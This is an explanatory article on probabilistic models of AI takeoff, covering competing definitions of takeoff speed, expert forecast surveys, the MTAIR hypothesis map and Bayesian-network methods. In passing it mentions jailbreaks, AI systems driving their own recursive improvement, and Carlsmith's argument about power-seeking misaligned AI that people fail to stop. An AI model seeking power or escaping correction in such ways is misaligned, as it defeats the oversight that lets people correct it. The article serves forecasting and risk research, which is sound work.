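# Probabilistic models of AI takeoff and what they show about expert disagreement

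## What is AI takeoff, and where do expert forecasts differ?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability, or somewhat below it, to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Researchers still disagree about whether it would take decades, years or days. A shorter takeoff would leave people less time to correct mistakes. The French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into breaking its rules. Developers now find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to fix every jailbreak before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely.

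Forecasters have laid out what experts disagree about in maps of linked hypotheses, probability networks, written scenarios, and growth models that anyone can run with their own numbers. Each is easier to understand if you know which question its builders were trying to answer.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about takeoff tend to conflate four questions. The first is the timeline, or when AI will reach a particular milestone. The second is takeoff speed, or how quickly AI's abilities will grow after that. The third is continuity, meaning whether those abilities will grow steadily or jump at some point, for example when a researcher finds a missing insight. The fourth is whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest or many will advance roughly together.

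Someone can answer "soon" to one of these questions and "slow" to another. Ajeya Cotra, who has forecast AI progress for years, suspects in Planned Obsolescence that many people who worry little about AI expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a human professional) within a few years but think it will change the physical world very slowly. She grants that the answers are correlated, so a person who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects a later start.

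A gradual takeoff can also be fast. In the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point beside it. He also points out that, oddly, AI is further along at every date on a "slow" path than on a "fast" one. On the slow path, early AI systems already speed up research a little, while on the fast path not much happens until the leap.

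Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a long debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff, while Paul Christiano has taken over the gradualist side from Robin Hanson. In practice, people who expect a sudden leap usually also expect a single winner, which makes sense if one team finds the insight behind it first. But a leap that rivals could copy within weeks would still leave many leaders.

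### Three ways to measure the speed

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts lists the three speeds: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Both endpoints are vague. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines the second more exactly. Its artificial superintelligence must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is still hard to see how anyone would measure that.

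*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience. It is historically normal, however, for a slower doubling to come before a faster one. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found candidates only before 3000 BC.

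Output has the advantage that statisticians already measure it. But AI could become enormously capable while regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of machinery keeps its effects from showing up in output figures. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against Christiano's test and other uses of GDP in AI forecasting, or at least for attaching warnings to them.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures how long the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate takes to rise from 20% to 100%. It weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone now doing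 the work.

Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through one lucky success, such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. The measure deliberately begins earlier than Bostrom's because Davidson thinks the bigger disagreement is over the period between AI that is hugely useful but below human level and AI that matches people.

A hypothetical scenario shows how far the three can diverge. In 2030 AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and the share rises slowly to 100% by the start of 2042. Companies are slow to adopt it, so in 2038 it contributes almost nothing to a world output of $100 trillion. By the start of 2042 it adds $12.5 trillion to that. Adoption then surges, and AI's contribution grows tenfold over the next year, to $125 trillion. Total output doubles in that year, from $112.5 trillion to $225 trillion, after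 growing by only an eighth in the previous four years. (Growth of 3% a year in the rest of the economy would raise that eighth to about a quarter, still far short of a doubling.) Meanwhile, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in eight months.

| Measure | Result on this path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's bands | Eight months from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| Christiano's doubling test | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | Fast |
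| Davidson's task measure | Twelve years from 20% to 100% of tasks | Slow |

Davidson does not define a range for "slow" takeoff, but he gave an 80% chance that takeoff would last ten years or less, so twelve years is long by his forecast.

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* also argues that AI may barely register in the economy until it is about to transform it. A reply to the post estimates the growth rate that separates slow from fast takeoff. If AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year, the economy first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which, with a little ordinary growth, also doubles the economy. So on Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than about threefold a year, and fast if it grows much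 faster than that.

### Effective compute, simulation and percentiles

To forecast takeoff speed, Davidson measures AI progress on a common scale called effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains this year's model with three times as much computation as last year's, and better algorithms get twice as much out of each operation, effective compute has grown sixfold.

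On that scale, how long takeoff lasts depends on the distance to cover and the speed of progress. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, a distance of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts eight years. This calculation leaves out any help that AI itself gives to research.

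Both numbers are very uncertain (Davidson thought a distance of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible). A Monte Carlo simulation shows how that uncertainty affects the answer. A computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from their ranges, and collects the results. In a toy version, the distance is equally likely to be two, four or six orders of magnitude, and the speed is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year. The six combinations give takeoffs of 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 12 years. Over thousands of runs, about half give four years or less and about one in six give twelve.

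Forecasters usually report such a spread as percentiles. The result has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, and the 50th percentile is the median. Davidson's full simulation, which does include AI's help with research, gave a 10th percentile of 0.8 years, a median of 2.9 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years.

A forecast's spread can be very lopsided, which makes the median alone misleading. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a final forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085, so he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive more than 50 years after the median date. The group has since updated its forecasts, for instance in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

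### How wording moves the dates

Expert surveys don't require a model, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known example, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others predicted when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The survey called the task milestone "high-level machine intelligence", a label that other authors use for a weaker milestone, machines that can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work.

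The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they note that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question also followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation feel further away, but the survey cannot confirm that.

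They also asked for answers in two formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of arrival within fixed numbers of years. For the tasks milestone, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Tom Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), and they show the inconsistency directly. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

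The forecast also depends on how the survey answers are combined. Adamczewski merged the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median respondent's probability instead of the average. This gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, well away from both published figures. He had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, so 2073 is no more authoritative than those figures. His more useful finding is that respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

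### The spread in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). The panel forecast when a commercially available AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

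The words "supposing that it does" make these conditional probabilities: chances worked out on the assumption that something else is true. A forecaster who gives AGI this century an 80% chance, and gives it even odds of arriving by 2050 if it comes this century, believes in a 40% chance by 2050, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. On the experts' figures the overall chance would not reach 50% until about 2057. (That is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

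In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a far earlier date. He expects superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it plausible in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has recently made spectacular progress, and that automating AI research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year.

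The 2030 and 2050 dates describe different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of the disagreement. Patel defines superintelligence as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which requires more skill than the panel's milestone. But the panel's milestone requires commercial release and a limit on cost, which Patel's does not. It also depends on opinion, because the panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

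That last detail can matter a lot. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another question put to the same panel, about the share of panelists who would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030. Someone might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. That person should answer 27%, nearly three times the probability they give to rapid progress. The panel's organisers corrected their description of the question but maintained that their main findings stood.

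The panel also answered earlier, in April and May, whereas Patel's view changed mostly in the three months before November. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, which is much closer to the panel's 25% date of 2039. Patel's "by 2030" is also one person's expectation, given without percentiles, while the panel's 2050 is the middle of many forecasts.

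Even so, a cost limit and a vote among panelists seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Patel sets the higher bar for ability and still expects AI to clear it some twenty years sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes some of the disagreement across the field to differing definitions, but notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

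When experts do contradict each other, they may disagree about parameters or about structure. In a parameter disagreement, they accept the same model but put different numbers into it. For example, two people might agree that takeoff time is distance divided by speed, and that effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If one thinks the distance is two orders of magnitude and the other thinks it is six, they will forecast takeoffs of four and twelve years. Evidence about the distance could bring their forecasts together. In a structural disagreement, they differ over which factors belong in the model or how those factors connect. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks someone might find a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning, which would make calculations about compute irrelevant.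 Changing the distance or speed in Davidson's formula would not capture that view.

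## How can the takeoff debate be drawn as a map of linked hypotheses?

A structural disagreement is easier to show on a map of hypotheses than in a formula like Davidson's. Each disputed claim has its own box, and arrows connect it to the claims it bears on. One box could contain "one new insight will suddenly make AI far more capable" and another "more compute will make AI steadily more capable." Readers can follow the arrows to see what else would change if either claim were true.

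The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) published a detailed map of this kind in 2021 and 2022. It covers the whole debate about catastrophic risks from AI, including takeoff.

### From a diagram to a software model

MTAIR grew out of a diagram in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, by the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019). They drew the hypotheses that they thought divided their field, to help people find exactly where they disagreed. Many of the boxes hold a question, such as whether today's machine learning methods will scale up to AGI. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the question to whatever each answer favours. The arrows stand for evidence rather than logical proof, and Cottier and Shah told readers not to follow an arrow blindly if they disagreed with the reasoning beside it. They also left out some arrows to keep the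 diagram readable. One that a reader suggested was rejected because the connection was too weak.

One box was about whether there would be "discontinuous, explosive growth" in AI's abilities on the way to the first goal-directed AGI, and another was about the same kind of growth afterwards. Cottier and Shah thought such growth before AGI would most likely come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a big increase in resources, and after AGI from an AI that improves itself. Separating the two periods was useful because published arguments had often blurred them. But each box still combined suddenness with explosiveness, so Christiano, who expects explosive growth without a sudden jump, would have had trouble answering yes or no.

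In July 2021, David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* introduced a series of eight posts aimed at mapping the debate and then turning the map into software that could take probabilities. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project's first year, and several volunteers from outside the laboratory joined. The team drew the map in Analytica, a commercial program for building influence diagrams, which show how uncertain quantities and decisions affect one another.

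Each node on the map is one hypothesis or quantity. A module, which has a bold outline, opens to show a smaller map. According to *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by the maker of the Analytica software, blue nodes are disputed claims, green ones are research agendas and red ones are catastrophes. An arrow from node A to node B means that learning about A should change your estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. The arrows cannot form a loop.

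*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, 2021) describes the takeoff part of the map. This part starts from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the weaker sense of machines that can do, or could quickly learn to do, almost all economically relevant information-processing work. One module covers a sudden jump in ability around HLMI, and another covers an intelligence explosion. Both feed into two other modules, one on economic growth and one on how many projects will have powerful AI.

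All of this rests on an earlier module of general arguments about intelligence, which supplies answers to four questions:

- How hard is it to improve an AI's intelligence further when it is near the human level?
- Do improvements become exponentially harder, or worse, beyond that level?
- Is there a ceiling on intelligence not far above humans?
- Does progress depend mainly on how intelligent the existing systems are, or on something else, such as the speed of physical experiments?

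### A jump around the human level

Martin and Eth define a discontinuity as a very large and very sudden jump in AI's abilities, well above the previous trend. They exclude rapid self-improvement because it belongs to the intelligence explosion module. The jump could take AI up to HLMI, from HLMI to something far more capable, or both.

How AI might jump to HLMI depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle. If researchers already have the right algorithms and are waiting for enough computing power, a jump would require a system with slightly too little compute to be far less capable than one with enough. If ability instead rises smoothly with compute, the AI of the year before will be nearly as good. Whether there is a jump may depend on the kind of HLMI. The MTAIR team considered several routes, including scaled-up deep learning, evolutionary algorithms and whole brain emulation,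 which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Martin and Eth assume a fixed likelihood for each and admit that this node needs much more detail.

If software is the last obstacle, the jump in AI capability could come from a "missing gear", a component without which the rest of the system hardly works. Whole brain emulation is a likely example, since an emulation that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of a brain's abilities. A missing gear might be just a small change to how developers train a model, rather than a great discovery.

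If there is no missing gear, the answer depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Martin and Eth assume that the breakthroughs are roughly equal in size. If two remain, the last one covers half the remaining distance to HLMI, which would be a big jump. If fifty remain, the last one covers 2%, so the AI just before it will already be almost as useful as HLMI.

They planned to judge what counts as "few" from the history of the field. They suggested that AI had gone through three major paradigms (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. "Few" would then mean at most two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs. An "intermediate" number would be three to nine paradigms and 10 to 100 breakthroughs, and anything above that would be "huge". But they had not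 settled on a definition of a breakthrough, and the bands don't mean much without one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell lists four breakthroughs still to come, including common-sense understanding of language and the ability to manage one's own thinking. Each of these might turn out to be a long series of smaller ones, in which case the total might not be "few".

"Few" also includes zero breakthroughs. If deep learning reaches HLMI with more compute and minor refinements, there is no final breakthrough to cause a jump, and hardware was presumably the last obstacle. Someone who expects no more breakthroughs and someone who expects exactly one would therefore both answer "few", even if they expect very different takeoffs.

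A jump upwards from HLMI could happen if the first such system overshot the human level. A "hardware overhang" could make the jump larger. In an overhang, far more computing power is available than the first HLMI needs, so its owners can immediately run many copies of it or run it much faster. Martin and Eth do not think an overhang is enough to cause a jump, because developers who approached HLMI gradually would also use up the spare hardware gradually. But if something else causes the jump, the new system can use all of that hardware at once.

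### An intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own improvement so much that progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. Martin and Eth allow this to happen well after HLMI arrives, so a person can expect an explosion and still reject a jump. They also don't think it matters which kind of HLMI comes first, because they assume that if the first kind cannot set off an explosion but another kind can, someone will eventually build the other kind.

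On the software path, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which do better research. This becomes explosive only if improvements do not become exponentially harder, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on something that cannot go any faster. The argument that these three conditions are enough starts from the definition of HLMI as a machine that can do almost all economically useful mental work. Such a machine can also do AI research, so it should accelerate AI research as it accelerates everything else, unless AI research is special in some way. The three conditions rule out the ways in which Martin and Eth think it could be special.

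The condition about what limits progress combines several different objections in a single node. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, argues that generations of AI can't improve one another in isolation, because they need feedback from an environment that they can't speed up. Others might worry that training experiments take months, or that chip factories take years to build. All three objections would lead to the same answer on the map, even though slow factory construction wouldn't prevent someone from finding a better algorithm. Martin and Eth call this a significant point of disagreement and say that a later version of the map should break it down further.

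On the hardware path, AI systems design better chips, better chips allow more AI systems to run, and the additional systems do more chip research. AI as a whole could then become explosively more capable even if no individual system became smarter on a fixed amount of hardware. This requires that hardware improve in step with the number of hardware researchers, that it not become much harder to improve, and that it still have plenty of room for progress. Either path is enough on its own for an explosion.

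### Growth and concentration after HLMI

Martin and Eth use "takeoff speed" to mean how fast the economy grows once HLMI has matured as a technology, not how long the takeoff period lasts. They assume that an intelligence explosion would make growth roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling of output taking less time than the one before until growth runs into physical limits.

If there is no explosion, Martin and Eth expect the economy to settle into a new, faster rate of steady growth. They start from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, which each greatly sped up growth, and say that after a third transition on the same pattern the economy would double in perhaps days to weeks. They then raise or lower the growth rate according to how easy it is to improve AI at the human level and beyond. They planned to report a very wide range. Two past transitions are weak evidence, and Martin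 and Eth concede that regulation and slow political processes could hold growth back or even cause periods of stagnation while AI itself was accelerating.

The last module is about whether many projects will have comparably powerful AI or a few will dominate. It leaves out a Manhattan Project-style effort that concentrates most of the world's research from the start. A sudden jump makes domination likely, because one project will presumably get there first. Even without a jump, high fixed costs could keep most competitors out, and a leader might reinvest its profits in hardware and pull further ahead. Secrecy and buying up or eliminating rivals would also help the leader. But laggards will catch up more easily if imitating a successful AI is easier than inventing one, or if AI systems can readily trade improvements to their code.

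A fast takeoff only indirectly affects how far ahead the leading projects get, because no project gets further ahead if they all speed up equally. Martin and Eth still expect faster takeoffs to favour the leaders, since AI would accelerate more than the society around it and everyone else would have less time to respond.

### Four positions on the map

Martin and Eth used the four modules to compare the positions of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and an unnamed sceptic. They based the three named positions on their own understanding of what the men had said publicly.

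| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Will there be a jump around HLMI, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How fast will the economy grow? | Faster and faster, with no significant slower doublings on the way | Faster and faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years, or more slowly |
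| Will many projects have powerful AI? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano agrees with Hanson about the jump and with Yudkowsky about the explosion, so putting the three on a single line from "slow" to "fast" would be misleading. Hanson and the sceptic both reject an explosion and differ only on growth, so their disagreement must come from how much weight they give to past economic transitions and how hard they think it will be to keep improving AI. Hanson's estimate of weeks to months is somewhat slower than the days to weeks that Martin and Eth get from history alone.

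Nobody in the table expects a jump without an explosion, though the map allows for it. That could happen if adding a missing gear suddenly brought an AI to the human level and further improvements then proved extremely hard.

### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano part

Yudkowsky and Christiano give opposite answers about whether many projects will have powerful AI. If we follow the arrows back from that question, the disagreement comes from how they expect AI to progress. Yudkowsky expects a jump, which would leave one project in front, while Christiano expects steady progress that rivals can match. Both expect an intelligence explosion, and they can agree that improvements will not become exponentially harder, that any ceiling is far away and that intelligence is what limits progress.

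The next step back on the map covers the causes of a jump. Christiano finds it implausible that a few missing key insights are holding back AI progress. The MTAIR team interprets this as a belief that improvements are hard to make near the human level, since a few insights would not add up to much if each brought only a small gain. Yudkowsky's position requires improvements near that level to be easy. So the two disagree on the first of the four general questions about intelligence, but not necessarily on the other three.

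Arguments from human evolution, human culture, the brain, machine learning and the history of AI all bear on that question. The two sides interpret evolution, for example, in different ways. Intelligence seems to have risen unusually fast in the human line after it split from that of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's side argues that intelligence increased hugely without a huge change in how strongly natural selection favoured it, so the improvements must have come easily. Christiano's side argues that selection was not constant. If selection for intelligence was very weak in earlier primates and then became strong, you would expect a fast rise even if each improvement was hard.

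A dispute about whether one AI project will dominate the world therefore depends partly on how strongly natural selection favoured intelligence in our ape ancestors. Biologists might find evidence on that question, but settling it might not bring Yudkowsky and Christiano much closer to agreement. Human evolution may be a poor guide to AI, which learned to handle language early in its development, whereas our ancestors acquired language very late. Yudkowsky also has other arguments. He thinks the small size of the human genome suggests that the brain's basic design is simple, and he treats the scientific method as a single insight that suddenly gave people much more control over nature.

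The MTAIR team also inferred, without Yudkowsky or Christiano saying so, that the two disagree about how hard AI is to improve. The team was looking for an unstated belief that would connect each man's arguments to his conclusions. This choice seems reasonable for these two, but it works less well for someone who thinks today's methods are a dead end and one great insight is missing. That person would say that current machine learning is hard to improve, which on the map counts as evidence against a jump, yet they expect one. They could correct for this by answering "few" when asked how many breakthroughs remain, but the evidence from machine learning would still count against a jump.

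### One scale for intelligence, ability and usefulness

Martin and Eth treat an AI's intelligence, abilities and economic value as roughly the same thing, while admitting that no single measure captures them all. They give a deliberately cartoonish example in which this assumption fails. Suppose more compute raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%. Its error rate has fallen tenfold, perhaps exactly as the trend predicted, so its test results haven't jumped. But if the weaker model could plan only a day ahead and do little more than write news articles, while the stronger one can plan a year ahead and run a company, its economic value has jumped enormously.

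Economic value matters more to the takeoff debate than test scores do, but most of the evidence is about test scores. Martin and Eth accept that there may be no direct evidence of how usefulness grows with compute until AI is much closer to HLMI.

The single scale also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of jump. In one, intelligence increases suddenly. In the other, intelligence rises steadily, but all humans fall within a very narrow band of the scale, so a small rise takes AI from below everyone to above everyone. Martin and Eth treat these as basically identical. They would look quite different to someone trying to predict a jump, because in the narrow-band case a good measure of intelligence would show steady progress until AI overtook people.

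Some philosophers doubt that intelligence falls on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even in the areas where it excels. Such an AI might be superb at AI research but fail at much ordinary office work. It could then speed up its own development before it qualified as HLMI. The intelligence explosion module has no place for a feedback loop that begins that early.

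The map includes a node for the view that minds cannot be ranked by general intelligence. On the map, this view counts in favour of a ceiling on intelligence close to the human level, and so against an explosion. But someone could hold the view without believing in such a ceiling. The map treats a disagreement about its structure as a different answer to one of its own questions.

### Arrows that are not causes, and loops that are missing

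Because an arrow represents evidence, it can seem to point the wrong way. For example, one arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs that remain. The date does not cause the number, but if you learned that HLMI was coming next year, you would conclude that few breakthroughs were left.

The difference matters if someone uses the map to make decisions, which was one of the project's aims. Suppose governments agree to delay HLMI by ten years. The delay doesn't change how many breakthroughs HLMI requires. But if an official simply entered the later date, the map would show that more breakthroughs were likely to remain and a jump was less likely, wrongly implying that the delay had made takeoff smoother. To avoid this, the official would have to cut the arrow between the date and the number of breakthroughs before entering the new date, and would need to know which other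 arrows to cut.

The ban on loops causes a different problem, because an intelligence explosion is a loop in which better AI leads to better research, which leads to better AI. The map can only represent this loop as a node with an answer. Working out how fast the loop runs requires a growth model.

Martin and Eth also leave out an explosion that happens only if software and hardware advance together. Suppose each new generation of software takes 1.5 times as much research as the last but makes AI researchers only 1.25 times as fast. Each generation then takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down. Suppose the same is true of hardware. If both advance together, researchers become about 1.56 times as fast with each generation (1.25 × 1.25), while the research needed still grows only 1.5 times. Each generation then takes about 4% less time than the last, and progress keeps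 accelerating.

Martin and Eth acknowledge that this could happen. Because they judge the two paths separately, the map would give "no explosion" in such a case, even though one would occur. This makes an explosion look less likely than the team's assumptions imply.

### How far the numbers got

The team meant to collect probabilities from experts for each node and then run a Monte Carlo simulation. When Martin and Eth described the takeoff modules, the team had built a dashboard on which people could enter their own numbers, but much of the quantitative work was still only planned, including the methods for counting breakthroughs and estimating the new growth rate. In the last post of the sequence, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, Manheim reported that the team had tested its methods for questioning experts only on its own members. He also suggested that the map might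 prove more valuable than any numbers attached to it.

A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022 and described an initial software version that could take probabilities. According to Analytica, Aryeh Englander, one of the project's leaders, worked with two executives of the software's maker in a second phase to quantify some elements of the analysis.

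*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents the working quantitative model that the project eventually published. The model has roughly 150 objects, and anyone can run it in a web browser. It follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that seek power, rather than the takeoff map, and it uses estimates from people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The argument runs through a chain of conditions, such as whether anyone will deploy misaligned systems and whether people will fail to stop them. None of the conditions is about a jump, an intelligence explosion or the number of leading projects, so Yudkowsky and Christiano could enter their views on takeoff only indirectly, for instance through the chance that people would react in time. The takeoff map seems never to have produced a published probability for any of its four outputs.

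Englander later described MTAIR as "a previous project I led" in an application on the funding site Manifund to continue a PhD on decisions under extreme uncertainty. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), Valentin Jakob Meyer credits the MTAIR team with showing that formal models of these arguments were possible, though laborious to build by hand. Meyer's system uses language models to extract the structure of a written argument, then add probabilities to turn it into a network. Meyer reports that this cuts weeks of effort to minutes, but that the extraction is still imperfect and the validation preliminary.

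## How do probabilities enter the map, and how are two experts compared on it?

A map of hypotheses becomes a Bayesian network once someone assigns probabilities to the possible answers at every node. A node with no incoming arrows needs only a probability for each answer. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each answer for every combination of answers to the nodes whose arrows point to it.

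On MTAIR's map, for example, the number of breakthroughs still needed for HLMI affects the chance of a sudden jump. To use invented numbers, suppose an expert gives a 0.3 chance that only a few remain, and the table for the jump node gives a 0.6 chance of a jump if few remain and 0.1 if many do. The overall chance of a jump is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25. The network can also be used to reason backwards. If a jump did happen, the chance that few breakthroughs had remained would rise from 0.3 to 0.72, because that case accounts for 0.18 of the 0.25.

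The tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no node needs eight probabilities if three other yes-or-no nodes feed into it, and 1,024 if ten do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this growth among the limits of Bayesian networks, along with the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts.

A fault tree needs fewer numbers. It starts from an event that engineers want to avoid and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale example in 1975, in a study of reactor accidents. An AND gate means every cause below it must occur, so you multiply their probabilities. An OR gate means one cause is enough. MTAIR's account of an intelligence explosion contains both kinds of gate, because either a software path or a hardware path would be enough, and each path has several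 conditions. If the software path had a 0.5 chance and the hardware path an independent 0.3 chance, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

You can solve a small network by hand, but for a large one a computer usually runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it draws answers for the starting nodes, uses them to pick the matching row in the next node's table, draws again, and continues until every node has an answer. In the breakthrough example, about 2,500 of ten thousand runs would produce a jump.

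Fault trees suit a power grid, whose parts have known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an AI system has no such clearly defined parts and may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. They ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends tools that describe uncertainty without probabilities. Bands are more honest than exact probabilities when evidence is thin, but they make experts harder to compare. A band from 0.1 to 1 would group an expert who says 0.15 with one who says 0.9.

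### Getting probabilities from experts

The MTAIR team wanted to clarify vocabulary before asking for numbers. Asking experts when HLMI will arrive is of little use if they understand the term differently or reject the concept. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* therefore proposes pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert receives cards bearing terms from the AI safety debate, groups them in whatever way seems useful and explains the groups aloud. The expert can add new cards or put copies of one card in several groups. If two experts make very different piles, they may have different models of the subject. The team had not found a good way to summarise the results except by discussing them at length.

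An expert's answer can change the map as well as supply probabilities for it. For example, someone who says that hardware progress depends on whether early AI speeds up the economy is proposing a new arrow as well as giving a number. In a field with a settled structure, experts could check the arrows and give a probability distribution for each uncertain node, and the modellers might then average the answers node by node and run the simulation. The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as doubt about whether anyone can forecast this far ahead.

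Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) carried out the kind of numerical elicitation that MTAIR had only planned. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, they built nine Bayesian networks, each for a different type of AI-assisted cyberattack. Every network combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. For one network, the researchers recruited nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how these factors would change as AI scored higher on hacking benchmarks. They used a modified Delphi process, in which the experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then estimated again.

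*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), sets out the general method. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range around it. The modelers fit a distribution to the answers, then use Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertainty in all the inputs.

In the cyber project, the experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attacks, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The estimates also varied more when the benchmark tasks were harder. This is discouraging for models of takeoff, because many of their inputs are open-ended quantities about AI well beyond anything the experts have seen.

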